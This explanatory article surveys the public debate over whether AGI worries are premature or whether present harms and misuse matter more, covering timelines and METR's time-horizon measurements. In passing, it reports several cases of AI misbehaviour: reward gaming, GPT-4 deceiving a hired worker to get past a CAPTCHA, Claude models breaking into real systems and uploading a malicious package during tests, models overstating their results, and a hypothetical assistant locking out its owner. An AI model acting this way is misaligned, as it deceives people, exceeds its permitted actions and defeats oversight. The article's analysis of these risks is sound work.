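# AI Risk in Public Debate: Whether AGI Is a Hypothetical Worry and Present Harms the Real One

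## The dispute and the terms it uses

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will do serious harm. The harms people have in mind range from fraud and unfair loan decisions to human extinction, and researchers, companies, journalists and politicians have argued for more than a decade about which deserve attention first. The argument reached a wide public in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Much of it is still about two common remarks, "this is not AGI, so why worry?" and "the real danger is what people do with it now."

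Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. The "not AGI" argument is that safety worries are premature because current models fall short of that. The misuse reply is that people misusing today's lesser systems are a nearer danger than a future AGI. These positions address different questions, though speakers often treat them as rival answers to the same one. The first is mainly about when the danger begins (once AGI exists), and the second is mainly about who does the damage (a person using AI as a tool). Neither settles how bad things could get, so someone can consistently believe that no current model is AGI, that criminals using chatbots are this year's problem, and that some later system might end civilisation.

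### What the words mean

A chess program is narrow AI, built for one task. The models behind today's chatbots are general-purpose AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines this as AI that can perform a variety of tasks. AGI is a stronger notion. A single AGI system could, for example, keep a firm's accounts, negotiate with its landlord and take over the job of someone who had left, all as well as a competent employee. There is no agreed test for AGI, and the definitions in use are loose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as performing well, as humans do, across "a wide range of tasks". A wide range is less than the full range, which is one reason people still dispute whether the strongest current models qualify.

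An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disease that killed a tenth of the world's people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a collapse or a tyranny as existential if humanity never recovers from it. Swoboda and colleagues note that people in public debate nearly always use the term to mean extinction, and they propose reserving it for that.

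Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to harm others. For example, a fraudster might clone a young man's voice from a video and use it to phone his grandmother and ask for money.

Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. It does not require malice or consciousness. A homework helper, for example, might learn to tell pupils their answers are right because pupils who hear that give it better ratings. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct but did not improve the answers. The developers had rewarded a stand-in for what they wanted. A system can also learn the wrong thing from its training examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent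 ignored it and went to the old spot.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, an assistant program with access to a bank account might change the password and keep making payments after its owner has told it to stop. The bank could still step in, but Bengio and colleagues keep the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". They judged that the systems they examined could not yet cause such a case. However, their evidence ended in December 2025 and they found the relevant abilities improving, so their judgement does not cover later models.

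Present harms are the damage that AI systems are already causing, through misuse or ordinary use. The phone call to the grandmother is an example of misuse. Ordinary use causes harm when a court's scoring program wrongly marks a defendant as likely to reoffend, even though nobody meant any harm and the software ran as sold.

### Three distinctions that the debate merges

When people set "present harms" against "existential risk", they usually have three contrasts in mind at once: near-term or long-term, certain or speculative, and caused by people or by the system. Swoboda and colleagues found that Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them with "immediate" and "tangible" risks. On the other side of the debate, Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns of extinction, has used "catastrophic",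 "extreme" and "existential" as if they were synonyms.

The contrasts come apart as soon as one sorts actual cases.

| Case | When | State of the evidence | What sets it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning fraud | Now | Well documented | A person |
| A court program misjudges defendants | Now | Well documented | Software in ordinary use |
| AI replaces junior staff | Now, if at all | Studies disagree | Employers' decisions |
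| A chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon | Possibly soon | Tests and modelling | A person |
| A misaligned system escapes control | Unknown | Laboratory studies and theory | The system |

Only the top and bottom rows fit the usual view that AI harms are either near, certain and caused by humans, or distant, speculative and caused by machines.

Job loss is an example of a harm that is near but still uncertain. In 2023 the journal Nature listed the elimination of jobs among AI's "well-documented harms". Three years later Bengio and colleagues reported that national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect on overall employment, while other research had found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The worry may well be right, but it was not well documented in 2023, even though it was about the present.

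Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so an uncertain harm can still be a serious risk. The philosopher Huw Price used the same idea in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to argue that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggested that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights.

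The obvious objection is that the rule would forbid almost anything, since one can always invent a large enough disaster. Price replied that the probabilities experts claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer, but the argument then depends on estimates that he himself calls imprecise and contested. His reply also shows only that the risk deserves a serious look, not how to divide money and effort between that risk and biased court software.

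The third contrast, between people and the system, is ambiguous because it can refer to what caused a harm or to who is responsible for it. A misaligned system would be the immediate cause of any damage it did, but the company that built it would still be responsible. The fact that people are to blame is therefore no reason to think misalignment unimportant. Swoboda and colleagues similarly question the claim that AI is dangerous only through human failings. They argue that if careless design and poor supervision count as human failings, then every technological harm comes from one, and the claim offers no guidance on what to do.

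Causes can also combine. Misuse could lead to loss of control, for instance, if someone deliberately instructed a capable system to evade human control. Extinction risk falls into both categories, since the literature that Swoboda and colleagues survey describes two routes to it: misuse or accident, for instance with engineered diseases, and systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

### How the argument ran from 2015 to 2023

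Some of the technical claims in this history are long out of date. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared preventing AI from turning evil with fighting overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a pressing problem there hundreds of years from now, once people had settled the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now." He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. Translation programs, he pointed out, had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people did.

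A year later, Ng gave a shorter version of the comparison. He told a conference that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. The short version leaves out his reasons, which are the part that can be checked. In the long version, without calling the danger impossible, Ng said that it was very far off, that nobody yet knew how to work on it usefully, and that the job market worried him more. He was also answering a particular fear, that software will become conscious or "evil", but the agent that went to the wrong spot for its coin did so without being either.

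The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. Crawford and Calo (2016) made an early and influential statement of it in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature that October. They argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in hospitals and courtrooms, and quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." They added that there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects of such systems.

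Crawford and Calo cited a finding by the news organisation ProPublica about software used by judges to estimate the risk of reoffending. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate for white defendants. They also cited a study of a program for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always moved such patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who had needed further care. By the definitions above, this is a small case of misalignment in a narrow system, a decade ago. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for studies of how such systems affect the people around them. Their evidence of the harms is good, but their only support for the claim of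 distraction was the observation that hypothetical scenarios had dominated public debate. They did not measure what research had lost as a result.

The dispute became headline news in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, among them Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and people remember it as a letter about runaway machines. It also asked whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and take over all the jobs. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit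 Gebru and colleagues on the harms of ever larger language models.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) did not welcome the citation of their paper and replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds drowned them out. They traced the hype to what they called a dangerous ideology, longtermism, which holds that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do today. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

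Gebru and colleagues also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, and listed three: exploited workers and stolen data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They were right that the letter doesn't address workers or data, but they overstated their case on synthetic media, since the letter asks about propaganda and calls for watermarks. Their deeper disagreement was over responsibility. They thought that talking about digital minds nobody can control excuses the companies: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

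In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google and began to warn about where AI was heading. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, answered that the risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day.

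The sentence gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how extinction would happen, and doesn't mention AGI. Its brevity let people with very different theories sign it and gave critics little to test. The accompanying press release was less one-sided than its reputation. It said that addressing the harms people were already feeling was crucial, and it quoted the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks.

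A month later, Nature (2023) published an editorial titled online *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors compared talk of extinction to a "magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention from the real issue. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation, so that debates about facial recognition in autocratic states, or about opaque software that denies people welfare or asylum, are "starved of oxygen".

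Both objections are claims about cause and effect. To support them, Nature's editors cited the frustration of researchers they had spoken to and quoted one critic of the industry. They said the real issue was the harm that AI systems "are causing now, or risk causing in future", which includes a good deal of speculation. Their worry that fake videos might sway elections was also a forecast, though of a nearer and smaller disaster than extinction.

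### The chain of claims

Nobody in this history denied that AI does some harm now or soon will. The disagreement is over what follows from that, and the popular case against worrying about AGI strings together several claims, each of which can be true or false without the others:

1. Today's models are not AGI.
2. Without AGI there can be no harm large enough to justify safety work now. The "not AGI" argument needs this claim as well as the one about today's models, though people seldom say it aloud.
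3. People who misuse today's systems are a nearer danger than a future AGI. Anyone who thinks such misuse could be catastrophic has already given up the idea that safety can wait for AGI.
4. Ordinary use of those systems also does harm, and dealing with that harm should come first.
5. Talk of existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms.
6. People who care about present harms should therefore want less talk of extinction.

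## The argument that current models are not AGI, so worry is premature

People usually compress this argument into a sentence, but it needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. Serious danger from AI requires AGI.
2. Current models are not AGI.
3. AGI is far off, or cannot come from language models at all.
4. Nobody can do useful work on its dangers until it is near.

Together, the four premises imply that safety work can wait, but that conclusion doesn't follow if any one of them is false. Most of the public debate is about whether current models are AGI. This focus is odd, because someone can accept that they aren't and still reject the other three premises.

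*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a July 2025 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a careful version of the argument. It says that AI firms are "not very close" to a system that could threaten people, that a misaligned narrow system does damage only within its own domain, and that there is "still plenty of time" to solve the larger problem. But it also calls building generally intelligent systems before anyone has made progress on misalignment "extremely risky", and it supports continued research on the misalignment of today's models, though not as the top priority.

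### Whether serious danger requires AGI

The premise is at least plausible if "serious" means extinction. To defeat every human attempt to stop it, a system would presumably need to plan, persuade, handle money and keep its own machines running, and those abilities are a good part of what people mean by AGI. The premise is much weaker if "serious" means bad enough to be worth preventing, because people misusing lesser systems can already do damage on that scale, and so can a lesser system that misreads its situation.

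Brookings defended the premise by arguing that AI models are tools, which do nothing unless people tell them to. It was aware of two cases that fit this description poorly. An agent trained to collect points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race. When researchers instructed GPT-4 to hire a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out, the model told the worker it was a human with poor eyesight. But the first case happened in a game and the second in a supervised test, and neither did much harm.

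Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

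A defender of the premise can fairly point out that people told these models to break into things and made the configuration mistake, so the models did not form a goal of their own and escape to pursue it. But a model can be misaligned without doing that. The testers intended attacks on pretend targets, and the models attacked real ones. Even if a narrow system stays in its own domain, that is little reassurance when the domain is computer networks, which hospitals and banks also use.

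The incidents show that misaligned action in the real world does not require AGI, but they leave open whether extinction does. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the companies were able to find out what had happened and investigate it, so none of the incidents amounts to loss of control as defined earlier. Many steps separate a model that breaks into a company's servers by mistake from one that could kill everyone, and the incidents are evidence about only the first few.

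A more general reason to doubt that AGI is the right threshold is that it is a bundle of abilities, most of which have no bearing on danger. A model that could not calm a frightened toddler would fail a strict test of AGI but could still be dangerous. Many forecasters worry most about one specialised ability, AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" might arrive. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Such a system might be useless at nursing or selling houses, but it could still shorten the time to whatever comes next, including AGI.

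### Whether current models are AGI

In September 2026, leading figures in the industry disagreed over whether AGI had arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the age of AGI had begun. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, citing Astra. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the people who first proposed the term, disagreed with both, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

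Companies define AGI differently, which is part of the trouble. OpenAI has defined it as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, while DeepMind requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system could therefore meet OpenAI's definition while failing at tasks nobody pays for, but lacking even one of those abilities would disqualify it under DeepMind's. Legg thought Astra could do some impressive things but doubted that it met even OpenAI's standard.

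Other definitions of AGI lead to even more varied answers. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, has proposed an "Einstein test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity. Almost every human who has ever lived would fail this test. Brookings cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that general intelligence presupposes sentience and that language models contain nothing that could support experience. On that view, no list of achievements would make a language model AGI. People can therefore correctly answer "yes", "not yet" or "never" about the same model, depending on their definition.

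The strongest sceptical case challenges the concept of AGI itself. In *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech argues that the fear of AGI comes from three mistakes: believing that a machine can have a single, general intelligence, anthropomorphically crediting machines with their own goals and a wish to survive, and assuming that a system that out-thinks people would thereby gain power over physical resources and institutions. He wants governments to regulate particular uses of computing and stop planning around an entity he considers imaginary.

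Much of this argument has merit. A machine can be strong in one ability and weak in a related one, which is seldom true of people, and the word "general" hides this. The events of 2026 bear least on Mueller's point about power. A very clever program still needs electricity, hardware and people who carry out its instructions, and nobody has shown that cleverness alone secures them. The point about anthropomorphism is weaker than it looks. The Claude models that broke into outside systems did so because they were pursuing a task and misjudged what environment they were in, which required no wish to survive. A system could also keep itself running because that helps with an assigned task, without wanting anything in the human sense.

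But if Mueller is right that AGI is an illusion, then "current models are not AGI" is trivially true and offers little reassurance, because something that cannot exist cannot mark the point where danger begins. Tech Policy Press made a related complaint in 2025, calling AGI a "thought exercise rather than a practical research agenda". Someone who accepts that has a reason to stop talking about AGI and ask instead what a given system can do and what happens when it goes wrong.

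On most demanding definitions, AI models as of late 2026 are not AGI. Legg agrees, but he concludes that worry is not premature. In the same report, he called the pace of improvement very, very fast, warned that capabilities must not get ahead of safety, and thought a proposal to slow the release of the most advanced models was worth considering.

### How far off AGI is

The best evidence for the premise that AGI is distant was a survey from March 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional body in the field, asked 475 AI researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. Brookings reported that 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. The association listed abilities it thought were missing, including long-term planning, memory, continued learning after training, causal reasoning, and interaction with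 the physical world. Brookings also quoted the computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe."

That was a fair account of expert opinion in early 2025, but the question was about method, and people have often quoted the answer as if it were about dates. A researcher can believe that scaling will not be enough and also that somebody will discover the missing technique next year. In addition to training on language, the laboratories have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, so the remark about language could be true and still barely apply to the models of 2026. The survey is also poor support for relaxing about safety. According to Tech Policy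 Press, 77% of the respondents preferred to give priority to AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI."

Some of the case made in 2025 now looks weaker. Brookings wrote that language models showed no sign of the exponential improvement of earlier years, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

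In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also disclosed that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

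Other results from the same autumn suggest the opposite. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

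These findings are compatible. A laboratory can move twice as fast because agents write its code and monitor its experiments overnight, while people still supply most of the good ideas. Roughly speaking, forecasters disagree about whether agents will start to supply good ideas too.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
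| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
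| Superforecasters on the same panel | April and May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

The last two rows come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and both groups answered on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. The twenty-year gap is large, but part of it exists because the forecasts are about different milestones. Beating strong professionals in every desk job is far harder than being minimally general, and harder than being excellent at AI research. The panel also answered before the autumn's results came out. Legg and Hassabis help run a company that is trying to build what they are forecasting, which gives them better information than the panel had but also a reason to sound optimistic.

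The forecasts change quickly. In September Legg was still giving minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he and his colleagues moved to 2027 within a week of METR's report on Anthropic. Forecasters who revise that fast after one partly redacted document do not know the date very well, and their next revision could go in either direction. But the table does rule out confidence that AGI is far away. Even the panel's slower medians leave half the probability on earlier dates, within the working lives of people now at university.

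### What time horizons can and cannot tell

Much of the belief in short timelines rests on a single chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The chart plots models' time horizons. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure this, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same set. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional an hour, though the model itself is usually much faster.

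For the years 2019 to 2025 METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling at about 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. (Press accounts speak of "a work week", which is a little generous to 27 hours.)

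Extending the line takes one formula. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the starting point, and each doubling takes 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours:

- 167 ÷ 27 ≈ 6.2, which is about 2.6 doublings, or 9.5 months.
- 2,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 74, which is about 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, for a working year of 2,000 hours.

Counting from November 2026, a model would reach tasks that take a person a working month in about September 2027, and tasks that take a working year in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, these steps would take about 18 and 43 months, so a model would reach year-long tasks in mid-2030.

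An error in the starting horizon shifts the projected date only modestly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If today's true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, it would reach a working month only about four months later. The projection depends more on whether the growth continues and whether the time horizon measures what people think it does.

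A 2,000-hour horizon does not mean that a model could do someone's job for a year. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, listed such misreadings for METR (2026). METR's tasks are all self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a human, whereas most jobs that take people months involve working with others. Kwa wrote that the data cannot show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for an employee on a three-year project. A 50% success rate is also too low to justify handing work over. Kwa noted that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% or better, and measuring horizons at 99% would take about 300 very varied tasks for each range of task lengths.

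According to Kwa, horizons also vary widely by type of work. They were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen. He put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Calling a model AGI is a claim about its breadth, which a single number from mostly software tasks cannot measure.

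The clearest example is in METR's own update of November 2026, which added a few tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers to use, and the staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models had improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below" the bar for every model a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest. But that is one step on a coarse scale, which isn't enough to compute a doubling time.

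The growth may not last, for a related reason. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which are also the easiest to put into a benchmark. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check. The chart is also least certain at its long end, because the human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out.

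Each doubling of the time horizon need not be an equal step in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Today's horizons are far longer than 30 minutes, so the finding mainly affects how we interpret past progress, some of which involved little increase in difficulty.

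*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest attack on METR's chart, using OpenAI's and Google's own records of how agents perform on work their employees assign. At an 80% success rate, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. Going from 16 minutes to a working month would require more than nine doublings, which would take nearly three years even at 3.6 months each, and Naam argues that the real-world figure is growing more slowly than that. Critics have replied that some of the tasks may have been impossible for any worker, and that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is ahead.

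Time horizons could also start growing faster. Kwa mentions a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it wouldn't fall behind people at any length of task. If so, reaching AGI would require horizons to grow faster at some point than any fixed doubling time would allow, though nobody knows when. In a forecasting model the AI Futures Project was using at the start of 2026, changing one poorly known setting for that speed-up moved the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

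### Whether anyone can do useful work in advance

The most defensible part of Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars was the premise that early work is useless. He expected human-level AI to need new algorithms, so someone who spent 2015 writing safety rules for the systems they imagined might well have wasted the year.

This position is harder to hold now that anyone can study the predecessors of the systems people worry about. Brookings repeated the Mars remark with approval, but it also wrote that research on misalignment in current models might provide "valuable clues" to the later problem. By conceding this, Brookings gives up the premise that worry is premature. If researchers can learn something about future models by studying current ones, there is useful work to do now, and the only remaining question is how much of it to fund.

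Some safety work may be possible only before AGI arrives. The most capable models of 2026 write out part of their reasoning in words people can follow, which helps researchers see why a model did what it did. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become worryingly less readable. They added that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep the reasoning readable, and that developers could keep building stronger models if they designed for transparency from the start. If developers wait for AGI before taking an interest, the readable reasoning may be gone by then.

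The lead-time reply makes the same point about timing. The deadline for starting work is the date AGI arrives minus the time preparation takes. Suppose it takes ten years to work out how to keep such systems under control and to get laws and inspectors in place. If AGI comes in 2047, the work has to start by 2037, which is still a decade away. If it comes in 2028, the work should have started in 2018. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how long preparation will take, but starting too early wastes some money on salaries, while starting too late may leave no time to recover.

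The reply's weakness is its assumption that early work keeps its value. Ng's warning applies to any research tied to a design that the field later drops, and more money does not solve that problem. The reply is stronger for things that take a long time to build and do not depend on a particular design, such as a regulator with competent staff.

Price also draws an argument about the burden of proof from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets argued that the cold would make the rockets' rubber seals fail. The company's managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later asked put it at about 1 in 100. Price argues that the engineers needed only to show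 that failure was a real possibility, while anyone who wanted to launch needed to be very sure that it was not.

Applying the principle Price calls "big bang, low bar" to the "not AGI" argument means asking how sure the sceptic is of all its premises together. A sceptic might be certain that current models are not AGI and 90% confident of each of the other three premises. If those three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That leaves more than a one-in-four chance that at least one is false and the argument for waiting is unsound. An unsound argument does not mean a catastrophe will follow, but few people would board an aircraft whose safety case had a one-in-four chance of being unsound, even if they thought it would probably land safely.

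Price relies on expert estimates to answer the objection that such reasoning could justify any fear, but the table of forecasts gives some idea of how much experts differ and how quickly they change their minds. A better safeguard against inventing disasters is to ask whether evidence could change the estimate. Nothing that happens this year could make a vengeful demon more or less likely, but evidence from current models can change estimates of how dangerous a misaligned system would be. Models have broken into real companies during tests, which raises the estimate, and have failed to reinvent a training method, which lowers it.

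The principle also applies to disasters that could result from holding back AI. Many people could also die if we forgo medicines that AI might have found, or leave the most powerful systems to a hostile government, and someone who fears those outcomes can ask for a low bar just as Price does. The low bar is therefore a reason to fund research into a danger. It cannot by itself justify a drastic remedy such as halting development, because the losses that halting might cause have to be compared with those it might prevent.

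## The reply that people misusing today's systems are the nearer danger

The misuse reply does not depend on any view about when AGI will arrive. It requires a model that is cheap to use and good at something dangerous, even if it is good at nothing else, and somebody who wants to use it for harm.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new bioweapon needs a model with strong biological skills, and gains nothing if it can also do accounting. It compares such a model to a toddler with a gun, who can kill without understanding anything. Because AI has progressed unevenly, Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. It still considers AGI worth worrying about, but argues that AGI seems so distant that people stop listening when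 every danger is described in terms of it.

The prediction about uneven systems needs qualifying, because although hacking is a narrow skill, the models that criminals used for it in 2026 were mostly general-purpose. Much of these models' ability to break into software comes from their ability to write it, so companies trying to build general models are producing dangerous skills in the process.

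*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) is a popular version of the reply. Franzen, a technology journalist, was less afraid of an AI wiping out humanity than of humans who train AI systems and send them on destructive missions. Franzen argued that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if this was wrong, people would have other powerful AIs on their side. The article appeared in September 2026, soon after one researcher had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and another had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

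Franzen's fear of misuse is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with his calm about extinction. If people can train a powerful AI to kill, then intelligence alone does not make an AI value human life, and he loses his main reason for that calm. He could answer that only weaker systems would be so easy to corrupt, but he would need evidence for that.

### How cheap tools multiply damage

Damage can grow a great deal without any attack becoming cleverer. The figures in this table are invented to show how.

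| | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Loss per success | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks by hand | 100 | 10 | 1% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Cheap automation | 300 | 100 | 1% | $50,000 | $15 million |
| Cheap automation against better defences | 300 | 100 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

Automation triples the number of attackers and lets each of them make ten times as many attempts, so the damage rises thirtyfold. New attackers join because each attempt is now more profitable on average. A 1% chance of taking $50,000 is worth $500, which doesn't justify paying a skilled hacker $600 but does justify running a program for $5. When an attempt costs $5, it is worth making at any chance of success better than one in 10,000.

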